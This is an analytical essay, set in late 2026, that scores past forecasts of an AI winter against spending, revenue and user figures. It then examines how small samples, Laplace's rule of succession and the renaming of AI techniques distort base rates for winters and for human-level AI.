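None of the AI winters predicted since 2016 has arrived. In late 2026, spending on AI, the revenue of its main suppliers and the number of users were all still growing. But most of the sceptics set no deadline, so continued growth doesn't refute them. The most precise forecast on the other side, a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, is also still open. The sceptics did better on narrower questions. Several correctly predicted that a product would arrive late or disappoint its buyers.

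### Hanson's pipes

*This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a 2016 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, compares deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to an invention that improves only the largest pipes. Such an invention would make for dramatic demonstrations, but the total gain would be modest because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones. Hanson thought the same was true of predicting things from data. He quoted a computer scientist who said that most firms wanting advanced AI really needed linear regression, a simple statistical method, on cleaned-up data.

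Hanson concluded that the new methods could not "remake the world economy in two decades", a period that ends in 2036. He added that to the extent the boom rested on such grand hopes, it "must soon bust". The boom has lasted ten more years, which is hard to reconcile with "soon", but a boom resting on smaller hopes could have continued without contradicting him.

Unlike most sceptics, Hanson described the evidence that would have counted against his view. If deep learning were about to transform the economy, firms should already have been earning large new revenues across many uses, and share prices in the field should have been rising much faster than they were. Share prices have since risen much faster. Nvidia's rose 16-fold in the three years to October 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* By Hanson's test, the case for an economic upheaval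 is much stronger than in 2016, although investors may be wrong.

He may well have been right about the typical firm of 2016. But his argument was about companies making predictions from their own records, and it left out uses that don't require users to have or clean any data, such as asking ChatGPT to draft a letter.

Hanson did not change his mind quickly. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his opinion that, from the outside view, the boom looked no different from earlier ones. At a conference in late 2019, he asked the audience to forecast whether DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, would lose 20% of its staff within a year, which did not happen. Some people took the question as his prediction, but he explained that he had picked it because it was relevant and could be checked in a year.

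Peter McCluskey also made a forecast for the next five years or so in *Another AI winter*, the 2019 post where that discussion took place. He gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline, a 40% chance that it clearly wouldn't, and a 50% chance that the answer would be ambiguous. AI clearly didn't decline. McCluskey also offered to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computation in 2024 than in 2019, and he would have won easily. This second forecast was more useful because it named a quantity and a year.

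### Self-driving cars and the warnings of 2018

Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, published the best-known prediction of an AI winter on his blog on 28 May 2018. The post drew nearly 250,000 views, and VentureBeat reprinted it as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018).

Some of his evidence was weak. He saw a sign of fading enthusiasm in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's Twitter posts, which fell from 0.67 a day in 2017 to 0.26 in early 2018. But an earlier fall, from 0.61 in 2014 to 0.32 in 2015, had been a false alarm, and Ng posted at his highest rate in 2016.

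Piekniewski also argued that deep learning does not scale. Image-recognition programs that used 100 times as much computation as AlexNet were only somewhat better. He thought more computation would achieve little without far more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply it. He described image recognition fairly, but his argument predicted progress in the rest of the field poorly. Language models kept improving as developers made them larger, and much of the data came from the web.

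Piekniewski's doubts about self-driving cars were better founded. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March, and Tesla had not made the coast-to-coast drive it had promised. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported that Elon Musk had promised a fully autonomous car in 2018, General Motors in 2019, and Ford in 2021. All three dates passed without a fully autonomous car on general sale, but the delays did not hold back the rest of AI, and they were not permanent. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

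Piekniewski compared the AI winter to a stock market crash, which nobody can time but which is "almost certain" to happen at some point. He said he had no idea how deep it would be. Nothing could contradict a prediction with no date or depth. In *AI winter - update*, posted that October, he protected it further by saying that the bubble would take a while to deflate and that hype was a lagging indicator, so sold-out conferences did not count against him.

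His more specific remarks are easier to judge. He was "pretty certain" that "software 2.0", the idea of training programs instead of writing them, would fail as Japan's Fifth Generation project had. Software 2.0 instead became the basis of nearly every leading AI system. He also said that AI had still not solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously difficult video game, but added three days later that OpenAI had apparently done it.

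Despite its title, *AI Winter Sets In* reported little sign of a winter, even though DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million as of 2018. It noted that AI was already bringing in significant revenue.

### The Economist's autumn

In June 2020 The Economist published a long report on the limits of AI. In its introduction, *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in*, Cross wrote that "an autumnal breeze is picking up" but that another "full-blown winter is unlikely", because billions of people were already using the technology. Cross has been right so far, though people sometimes misremember the report as predicting a winter.

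By 2020 there was good evidence of a mild cooling in AI. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there was still a global shortage of them. MMC, a venture-capital firm, had surveyed European AI start-ups and found that 40% did not seem to use any AI. Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner analyst, said 2020 could be the year AI began to fall from the peak of the hype cycle.

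Cross's predictions about what the technology could do were less accurate. He thought self-driving cars might never arrive, and that chatbots' usefulness would be limited because they only appeared to understand. ChatGPT came out two and a half years later. Cross had written that these limits would hold "without another breakthrough", and large language models could count as that breakthrough, but OpenAI had described GPT-3, a much bigger version of an existing design, about two weeks before the report appeared. Much of what chatbots still needed was scale and further training rather than a new kind of program.

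### Eden's ceiling

Predictions of a bust resumed within months of ChatGPT's release. In *This AI Boom Will Bust*, Blankenhorn (2023) wrote in June that the investment boom "is doomed", beside a picture of Gartner's hype cycle. Investment has since grown for more than three years.

William Eden had made a more detailed case early that year in a long Twitter thread. He thought AI was too unreliable, would not get much better and would not make much money. On reliability, he asked which parts of the economy could put up with answers that were 99% correct, and concluded that they were not the parts where most of the value lies. This is a serious objection to using AI for long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and a program gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, the chance of a flawless result is

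0.99^100 ≈ 37%

Eden's most specific claim was about computation. He thought the world would probably not get more than another two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold increase, and that this would not be enough for AI to transform the economy. Sevilla and colleagues had found that the computation used to train notable systems grew about 4.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, developers would have used up a hundredfold increase in

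log 100 ÷ log 4.3 ≈ 3.2 years

or by about the spring of 2026. But Eden was talking about all the computation available in the world, not the amount behind a single system, and he gave no date. His ceiling is therefore still open.

The larger problem is that a ceiling on computation isn't a ceiling on capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same machines. Alexander, reviewing Cotra's model, cited an estimate that algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year. At that pace they would supply another hundredfold gain in

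log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

without a single extra chip. Eden may yet prove right about computation, but anyone who inferred from his ceiling that AI was nearly "played out" in 2023 was wrong.

### Grunewald's 5%

Erich Grunewald replied to Eden in March 2023 with *The prospect of an AI winter*. He worked on AI governance and disclosed that a winter would more or less put him out of a job. He defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment and gave a 5% chance of one by 2030. He blamed the earlier winters mainly on AI's failure to produce impressive results. Since the new systems did produce them, he thought a winter would probably require AI to stop becoming more useful. That could happen if making models larger stopped improving them, if models could not cope with situations unlike their training data, or if developers ran out of good data.

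Grunewald answered concerns about reliability by arguing that people judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always its least reliable. In a 2021 test, GPT-3 failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten numbers, even with 32 worked examples. When Grunewald gave ChatGPT the same task, it succeeded in all five attempts. Five trials is a tiny sample, but progress in mathematics and software since 2023 supports his general point.

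He conceded in a comment that his definition was "pretty inclusive". Investment could halve without the result looking much like a winter, and could even do so a few years before AI transformed the economy. Gartner's spending forecast, as Kitson reported it, illustrates this. If spending reaches $2.7 trillion in 2026, after rising 49.5% from 2025, a later fall of half would bring it to

$2.7 trillion ÷ 2 = $1.35 trillion

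against $2.7 trillion ÷ 1.495 ≈ $1.81 trillion in 2025. The industry would have met Grunewald's threshold while still spending three-quarters of what it spent in 2025. Gartner's total includes purchases that aren't investment, so this is only a rough comparison. The definition can also miss a real decline. If investment fell by 40% and stayed there for ten years, researchers would certainly call it a winter, but Grunewald would not have to.

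He made two other forecasts that have come due or soon will. Eden had cited estimates that answering a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a Google search, and Grunewald expected models like GPT-3.5, the one behind the first ChatGPT, to become as cheap as a search within three to six years. He based this on hardware, which was doubling in performance per dollar every 2.1 years, so that closing a gap of three to five times would take

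log₂(3) × 2.1 ≈ 3.3 years

log₂(5) × 2.1 ≈ 4.9 years

This proved far too slow. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, even a fivefold gap closes in under eight months. Grunewald was right that the cost objection would disappear, but he left out improvements in software. Companies then spent much of the saving on larger models and longer answers, so cheap queries did not lead to small bills.

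His forecast on profit did worse. He thought ChatGPT and many similar products would be profitable within one or two years, if they weren't already. Nearly three years later, Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* described OpenAI as "far from profitable", with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion. Grunewald had compared revenue with the cost of running ChatGPT, which one estimate put at $700,000 a day, or about $255 million a year. A product can cover its running costs while the company loses billions developing the next model, so he may have been right about ChatGPT itself, but he was wrong about OpenAI as a whole, which is what investors are paying for.

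### False alarms and real disappointments, 2024–2025

In the summer of 2024, the doubts spread from blogs to Wall Street. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* quotes Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who thought AI was unlikely to raise companies' revenue and warned that building things the world isn't ready for "typically ends badly". Nvidia's shares fell by about 27% between mid-June and 7 August. Later in August, The Economist published its article on AI losing hype, the source of the estimate that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the hype cycle.

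AI was only part of the reason share prices fell. A weak American jobs report and a rise in Japanese interest rates had set off selling around the world, and Japan's main share index lost 12% on 5 August 2024. Nvidia's shares were back at a record by October. People who took the fall as the start of a winter were mistaken, because two months of share prices did not show a change in AI funding.

Gartner put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2023 and said the technology would deliver transformational benefits within two to five years. It placed generative AI just past the peak in 2024 and in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. In January 2026, it put AI as a whole in the trough for the rest of the year. Generative AI's move from peak to trough took two years, which is quick compared with Gartner's earlier charts. The trough was a reasonable description of corporate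 buyers, even though total spending on AI kept rising. The two-to-five-year estimate can't be scored yet because it runs to 2028.

Two events in August 2025 seemed to confirm the disillusionment. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August after more than two years of anticipation, and many users found it underwhelming. After some complained about losing an older model, GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. But METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle, estimated that GPT-5 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person about two hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, OpenAI's leading model in April. This was ordinary progress, and it disappointed people because they had expected a leap. By February 2026, the best model could handle tasks about five times as long as GPT-5 could, though this estimate had a very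 wide margin of error.

The other event was a report from MIT's Project NANDA, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which news stories summarised as saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects. Their figures for tools built for a particular company or task were as follows: 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into production with a measurable effect. The 5% is therefore a share of all organisations, including those that never tried. Among the ones that ran a pilot, the success rate was

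5% ÷ 20% = 25%

About 50% of organisations had piloted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and 40% had deployed one, which is four in five of those that tried. To count as successful, the custom tools also had to produce a measurable financial or performance result within about six months, a standard that plenty of ordinary office software would fail. A 75% failure rate is still high, and it fits Gartner's account of stalled projects. But it describes one kind of corporate project in mid-2025 and can't show whether AI was useful to the people who used it. The same report found that employees at about 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work.

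### Money, revenue and use by the end of 2026

The most bearish predictions for 2026 came just before the year began. The publication *Transformer* thought a crash was likely because OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualised revenue. It doubted that AI would transform the economy quickly enough to keep investors calm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 2025 would be known as the year of the "peak bubble". He allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so higher prices in 2026 don't settle whether he was right, although they make it harder to call 2025 the peak.

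With less than four weeks of 2026 left, there has been no general crash. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* reported in November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. Kitson quotes Gartner as saying that higher memory prices had hardly affected demand for AI infrastructure. In the autumn, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* thought a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion was most likely.

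Nvidia's revenue is other companies' spending, however, so it shows that the boom was continuing but not that the investment was paying off. The number of users is better evidence of demand. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a figure of 1.2 billion for all its products in September 2026. The number of users nearly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, then grew by at most about half over the next year. Some slowdown was inevitable, because another tripling would have required more than a quarter of the world's population to use ChatGPT every week.

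Adoption by companies was patchier. Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in how they worked, and about 11% did not know what their own department had spent on it in 2025. The Russian site ServerNews (2026) reported that two senior Gartner analysts said at a Gartner conference in September 2026 that AI and its main developers were still not mature enough for corporate use.

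The financial argument for a bust has therefore survived, even though its timing has been wrong. Gartner (2026) warned in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return. If they kept spending at the current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of that spending could be at risk of impairment, meaning that the assets would be worth less than the owners had paid for them. The $8.5 trillion averages $1.7 trillion a year over the five years from 2026, whereas the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about $30 billion at the end of 2025. Cloud companies also earn money from data centres in other ways, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still very large.

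### Bets and prediction markets

Some sceptics have bet money on an AI bust, which requires them to define one. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a 2025 bet between Remmelt and Marcus, two members of the effective altruism movement. Remmelt would receive $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026 and pay $5,000 if it didn't. They defined a crash as at least two of these three conditions being met: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue in some quarter was below $8.5 billion.

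Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus, an experienced trader, gave him 4%. Both therefore expected to profit:

Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Marcus: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Remmelt will almost certainly lose his bet. OpenAI took in roughly $13 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was more than twelve times the threshold. He thought a crash by 2029 was likely, but that it would most plausibly hit investment and leave subscription revenue mostly intact. Because the bet measured revenue, he could lose it and still be right about the crash.

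Prediction markets have a similar problem. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, which opened in November 2025, pays out if at least three of six events occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which ends on 31 December 2026. Three of the events are a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their peak, a 40% fall in a fund of chip companies, and a 50% fall in the shares of one of five major hardware suppliers. The other three are a bankruptcy at OpenAI or Anthropic, the sale of OpenAI, and a fall in the rental price of the H100, an older Nvidia chip, to $1 an hour.

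The three share-price conditions tend to be met together, and meeting all three would be enough for the market to resolve "yes". In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Nvidia, the chip fund and the chipmaker TSMC had all fallen far enough from their peaks to meet them, so the AI bubble would have counted as burst under these rules. A "yes" would therefore be good evidence of a slump in chip shares but much weaker evidence of an AI winter.

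The odds have fallen during 2026. CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026) recorded 20.4% on 16 June, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) recorded 6% on 10 October. In between, South Korea's stock market crashed as demand for AI memory chips slowed. It would be easy to conclude that traders had become much more confident in AI, but most of the fall came from the calendar. There were 198 days left on the first date and 82 on the second. If traders had thought the daily risk was constant, the 20.4% would have shrunk to

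1 − 0.796^(82 ÷ 198) ≈ 9%

by October without any good news at all. The market is also small. In June it had 235 traders, with about $85,000 at stake.

Longer-range questions are vaguer. One on Manifold, where people bet with play money, resolves yes only if polls in several countries show that most people see AI as a threat and someone then deliberately causes an AI winter before 2030. Traders put the chance at 18%, and the question's creator will judge part of the result subjectively. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI bubble pop cause the next depression?*, stood at 44%, but it is about the cause of the next depression rather than whether a bubble will burst soon.

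The forecasting site Metaculus has had questions on the subject since June 2018, when Anthony (2018) asked what the value of an "AI winter index" would be at the end of 2021. Forecasters predicted −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5. A newer question is about annual investment in AI companies, a quantity close to the one Grunewald made a prediction about. Forecasters predicted $634 billion for 2025 and $1.91 trillion for 2032, in 2021 dollars. They evidently expect growth, but investment could halve in 2028 and still reach $1.91 trillion four years later.

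### Which predictions can be scored?

| Prediction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: the boom "must soon bust" | None | Wrong on any ordinary reading of "soon", but conditional |
| Hanson: deep learning won't remake the economy in two decades | 2036 | Open |
| Piekniewski: a winter is "almost certain" at some point | None | Too vague to score |
| Cross: a full-blown winter is unlikely | None | Right so far |
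| Eden: at most a hundredfold more computation | None | Open |
| Grunewald: 5% chance that investment halves | 2030 | Open |
| Grunewald: chatbot queries as cheap as searches | 2026–29 | Right, but much too slow |
| Grunewald: ChatGPT profitable | 2025 | Wrong for OpenAI as a company |
| Transformer: a crash is likely | End of 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Remmelt: 25% chance of winning the bet | End of 2026 | Almost certainly lost |
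| Gary Marcus: 2025 was the peak of the bubble | None | Looks wrong, but needs hindsight |

One open prediction comes from *What happens if we have another AI winter*, in which a forecaster expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at least slower progress, if AI has not radically transformed the economy by 2030. The forecaster points out that the cost of the largest training run grew from about $3–5 million in 2020 by two and a half orders of magnitude in five years. Another increase of that size would bring it to about $500 billion in 2030, which technology companies could not afford. The reasoning about spending is sound, and it implies that the current rate of growth has to end by about 2030. But spending that levels off at a very high level would not meet Grunewald's definition of an AI winter.

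Grunewald's forecast has a deadline and a threshold, but it is a probability, so a single outcome can't show that it was right. The boom's survival until now barely helps him. Suppose a rival had given a 50% chance of a winter by 2030 instead of 5%, and that both thought the risk was the same each year. About 55% of the time between March 2023 and the start of 2030 has passed. The probability of seeing no winter so far would have been

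Grunewald: 0.95^0.55 ≈ 97%

the rival: 0.5^0.55 ≈ 68%

A reader who began equally confident in Grunewald's view and the rival's should now think there is about a 59% chance that Grunewald's is the better one. If the rival had expected the bust to come late in the decade, when the bills for today's data centres fall due, the past three and a half years would hardly count against the rival's view.

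## How do small samples and renaming distort the base rates?

The record of past AI winters is too short to give a reliable base rate. If we count in years, the chance of a new winter beginning within five years is roughly 11% to 32%, depending on how many winters we recognise and which years we include. The chance that a boom ends in a winter is 50% or 75% if we count booms instead, but that figure has no time limit. Renaming mainly affects a different base rate, the share of AI techniques that succeed, and can make it look much too low or much too high.

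### Laplace's rule

Dividing the number of events by the number of chances is the obvious way to get a base rate, but it gives absurd answers when there are few cases. Someone who had seen only three sunrises would be certain of a fourth, and anything that had never happened would have a probability of zero.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula that avoids both problems. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

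(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession works like adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. According to the philosopher Norton, Laplace used the rule to set odds for a bet on another sunrise. He assumed 5,000 years of history, or about 1.8 million days, which made the odds about 1.8 million to one. The imaginary trials change the estimate a lot after three days but hardly at all after 1.8 million.

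Laplace's rule assumes that the chance is the same in every trial and that, before any evidence, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI winters, but the rule makes it easy to see how much each choice affects the answer.

### Counting years

Suppose that each of the 70 years from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 to 2026 was a trial in which an AI winter could have begun. On the usual count of two winters, the chance that one begins in any given year is

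(2 + 1) ÷ (70 + 2) ≈ 4.2%

If there was no winter across the whole field in the 1970s, as Haigh argued in Communications of the ACM, the count is one and the chance is

(1 + 1) ÷ (70 + 2) ≈ 2.8%

At a constant rate, the chance of at least one new winter beginning within five years is

two past winters: 1 − (1 − 3/72)^5 ≈ 19%

one past winter: 1 − (1 − 2/72)^5 ≈ 13%

These figures look more precise than they are. Even if we accept two winters and all of Laplace's assumptions, the yearly rate could plausibly be from about 0.9% to 9.8%. Over five years, the chance of a winter would be roughly 4% to 40%.

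Using years as trials might also seem arbitrary, since we could have used months or decades. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows how much this choice can change the estimate. Two seismologists have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, or 67%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because Laplace's rule starts with a 50% chance of an earthquake per trial, and 50% per year implies much more frequent earthquakes than 50% per decade.

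Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to treat time as continuous. If an event has happened S times in T years, they estimate the chance that it won't happen in the next t years as

(1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

If there have been two winters in 70 years, the correction gives a 19% chance of another within five years, or 13% if there has been only one. This hardly changes our figures, because one or two events in 70 years already provide some information about the rate. The correction changes estimates much more for events that have never happened.

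If we start the clock at the first winter we count instead of in 1956, the exponent in the formula becomes −S. The sample is then certain to include that winter, so its occurrence isn't evidence about the rate. Starting in 1974 with two winters gives a 17% chance of another winter within five years, and starting in 1987 with one gives 11%.

The choice of which years to include matters more. A new winter can't begin during an existing one, so winter years shouldn't count as chances for one to start. Excluding the conventional winters, 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, removes 12 of the 70 years and raises the rate to 5% a year and the five-year chance to 23%. We could also argue that a winter has to follow a boom, and exclude the quiet years between 1993 and the start of the deep-learning boom in 2012. That leaves 39 boom years and raises the five-year chance to about 32%.

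The length of a winter matters for the same reason. Suppose there was only one, but it lasted for the 25 years from 1987 to 2012. A winter could then have begun in only 45 of the 70 years, and the five-year chance is

1 − (1 − 2/47)^5 ≈ 20%

This is close to the 19% we get by counting two winters and ignoring how long they lasted, so two forecasters who disagree completely about the history could arrive at nearly the same number.

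A base rate also has to refer to the same event as the forecast. Grunewald gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030. The yearly rate of winters up to 2023 would have implied about 18% if there had been one past winter and 26% if there had been two. But he defined a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment, and nobody has investment figures that show how often that has happened since 1956. The gap may come partly from his optimism about the technology and partly from his definition.

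### Counting booms

Instead of years, we could count booms. The usual history has two before the present one, the early boom of the 1950s and 1960s and the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. If both ended in a winter, Laplace's rule gives the next boom a chance of

(2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75%

If only the second did, the chance is

(1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 50%

These figures are far higher than the yearly ones, but they don't contradict them. They are answers to a different question, whether a boom ends in a winter at all, however long that takes. At 4.2% a year, the chance of a winter reaches 75% after

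log(0.25) ÷ log(1 − 3/72) ≈ 33 years

At 2.8% a year, the cumulative chance of a winter reaches 50% after about 25 years. A forecaster could therefore believe that the present boom has a 75% chance of eventually ending in a winter, but only a 19% chance of doing so in the next five years. Quoting the 75% in an argument about what will happen by 2030 would be a mistake.

With only two booms, the answer also depends heavily on the rule. Laplace's is one of several reasonable choices. The statistician Harold Jeffreys's version adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, so two winters from two booms give 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%. Wagenmakers (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discusses a third rule, by the biologist J.B.S. Haldane. One way to derive it is to begin with an even chance that every case will turn out the same way. When all the cases so far have agreed,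 the result is Laplace's figure multiplied by (n + 3) ÷ (n + 2). For two booms this is

75% × 5/4 ≈ 94%

The same two booms therefore support 75%, 83% or 94%, and nothing in the history of AI tells us which rule to prefer.

Adding or removing a single case has a similar effect. If we treat machine translation as a separate boom that ended with the funding cuts after 1966, three out of three booms ended in a winter, and Laplace's rule gives 80%. If we instead add the mid-1990s burst of interest in neural networks as a boom that faded without a winter, two out of three did, and the rule gives 60%. By comparison, one more case would move the crash rate in Greenwood and colleagues' sample of 41 industry booms by only about one percentage point.

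Historians are also more likely to call a period a boom if it ended badly, because a rise that levels off looks like ordinary growth. If the list leaves out AI booms that leveled off, 75% is too high. Goldfarb and Kirsch reduced this problem by choosing innovations for their economic importance, but AI's history is too short for that approach to yield a large sample.

Even the outcome of the present boom won't settle how likely a boom is to end in a winter. If this one does, the estimate for the next boom rises from 75% to 80%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 60%. By then, the technology and the people paying for it may have changed so much that the first two booms are a poor basis for forecasting.

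### When successes change their names

Renaming creates a different kind of error. Suppose researchers develop 20 promising AI techniques, and 8 of them succeed. Six of the 8 then become known as something else, such as database features or route planning. The success rate we find depends on how we count those six.

| Treatment of the renamed techniques | Successes | Techniques counted | Success rate |
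|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 2 | 14 | 14% |
| Count them as failures | 2 | 20 | 10% |

We get the second row if we search for techniques that people still call AI. We get the third if we take an old list of AI projects, look for each one under its original name, and count any we can't find as failures. The third method gives a worse answer than the second, although it sounds more careful.

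Laplace's rule can't correct this. It pulls every small sample towards 50%, so for the second row it gives 3 ÷ 16, or 19%. A bigger sample with the same fault would only make us more confident in the wrong answer. With 200 techniques in the same proportions, leaving out the renamed ones still gives 20 successes out of 140, or 14%.

The distortion depends on successes changing their names more often than failures, and that isn't always what happened. "Expert systems", for example, became an awkward name because so many of the systems had disappointed. Suppose 9 of the 12 failures in our example had also been renamed or forgotten. Leaving out everything that no longer counted as AI would then give 2 successes out of 5, or 40%, which is the true rate.

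This makes a partial correction risky. A forecaster who has heard of the AI effect might trace all six renamed successes but not the nine missing failures. That gives

8 ÷ (8 + 3) ≈ 73%

or nearly twice the true rate. It is the same survivorship bias that makes recovery from the trough look normal to readers of Gartner's latest list. Successes are easier to trace, because someone is usually still selling or maintaining them.

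Rebranding other software as AI also pushes the rate up. Say that companies take 10 ordinary programs that already work and start selling them as AI. If we add them to the original 20 techniques, the success rate becomes

(8 + 10) ÷ (20 + 10) = 60%

None of the 10 was a risky research project, so they aren't evidence of how often such projects succeed. If we make both mistakes, leaving out the six renamed successes and adding the 10 rebranded programs, we get 12 out of 24, or 50%. That is closer to the true rate than we would get by making either mistake alone, but only by luck.

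Renaming can also change how long and deep a winter appears. The second winter looks at least a decade longer when dated by printed mentions of AI instead of conference attendance, partly because researchers preferred other names for their work.

Spending figures have the same weakness. As another invented example, suppose that companies spend $100 billion on AI, then cut the work by a fifth after a bust. If they also move half of what remains into budgets for "automation", the recorded spending on AI is

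$100 billion × 0.8 × 0.5 = $40 billion

This 60% fall would easily meet Grunewald's definition of a winter, even though four-fifths of the work continued. In a boom, companies relabel existing software budgets as AI, which makes new investment look larger than it is. Following the same companies and projects from year to year, whatever they call the work, would avoid both errors.

### Davidson's estimate for human-level AI

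The base rate for human-level AI is the hardest to estimate because nobody has built it yet. Sevilla and Erdil warn that Laplace's rule gives too high a probability when we already have good reason to expect a long wait, and they recommend using methods that account for that knowledge instead.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, develops prior probabilities for when human-level AI will arrive. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before considering the detailed evidence. These priors are "semi-informative" because they use a little general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who goes into isolation in 1956. Each year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research and that human-level AI doesn't exist yet, but nothing about what AI systems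 can do. Davidson then asks what probability this person should give to human-level AI arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson first tries Laplace's rule, treating the 64 years to 2020 as 64 failed attempts. The chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ 66, and the chance by 2036 is

1 − 65/81 ≈ 20%

Under the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. The ten-year figure would have been 99% if each trial were a month instead of a year. No sensible person expects such an ambitious project to succeed that quickly, and 64 years of failure only partly correct for such optimistic starting estimates.

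Davidson therefore chooses the starting chance separately. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next trial is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of imaginary successes, which sets how strongly the forecaster holds to the starting chance. A large v means that failures hardly change it. Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson prefers an N of 300 and a v of 1, so 64 failures reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of success by 2036 is then

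1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

Most of the difference between 20% and 4.2% comes from N, which Davidson chose by judgment. He used four reference classes and considers all of the resulting arguments fairly weak. The class he finds most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, so this class has survivorship bias too. He allows for this by using a more conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an N of 300.

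The other classes give somewhat different values. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that the starting chance should be below about 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building human-level AI. The last class is a check on the method, because scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and if each had a high yearly chance, we should expect far more of them to arrive than do.

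Davidson puts the starting chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. If each year counts as a trial, this range gives a 1.5% to 9% chance of human-level AI by 2036. He thinks someone else could reasonably choose a starting chance three times higher or lower, so the formula makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't resolve it.

### How much should the winter years count?

When each calendar year is a trial, 1990 counts as much as 2020, although far more people were working on AI in 2020, with much better computers. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions. One defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, and the other as a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. His central estimates for 2036 are 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computation.

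These definitions can make a winter year count for less. If the total of researcher-years grows by 11% in a boom year, that year contains

log(1.11) ÷ log(1.01) ≈ 10.5 trials

If each 1% increase in cumulative research effort counts as one trial, a winter year with only 3% growth contains about 3 trials. Failing to build human-level AI that year is then weaker evidence that it is hard, because researchers added less to what they had already tried.

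In practice, Davidson's researcher-year estimate doesn't make this distinction. He had no good yearly count of AI researchers, so he assumed a constant growth rate from 1956 to 2036. As a result, every year contains the same number of trials, including the years in AI winters.

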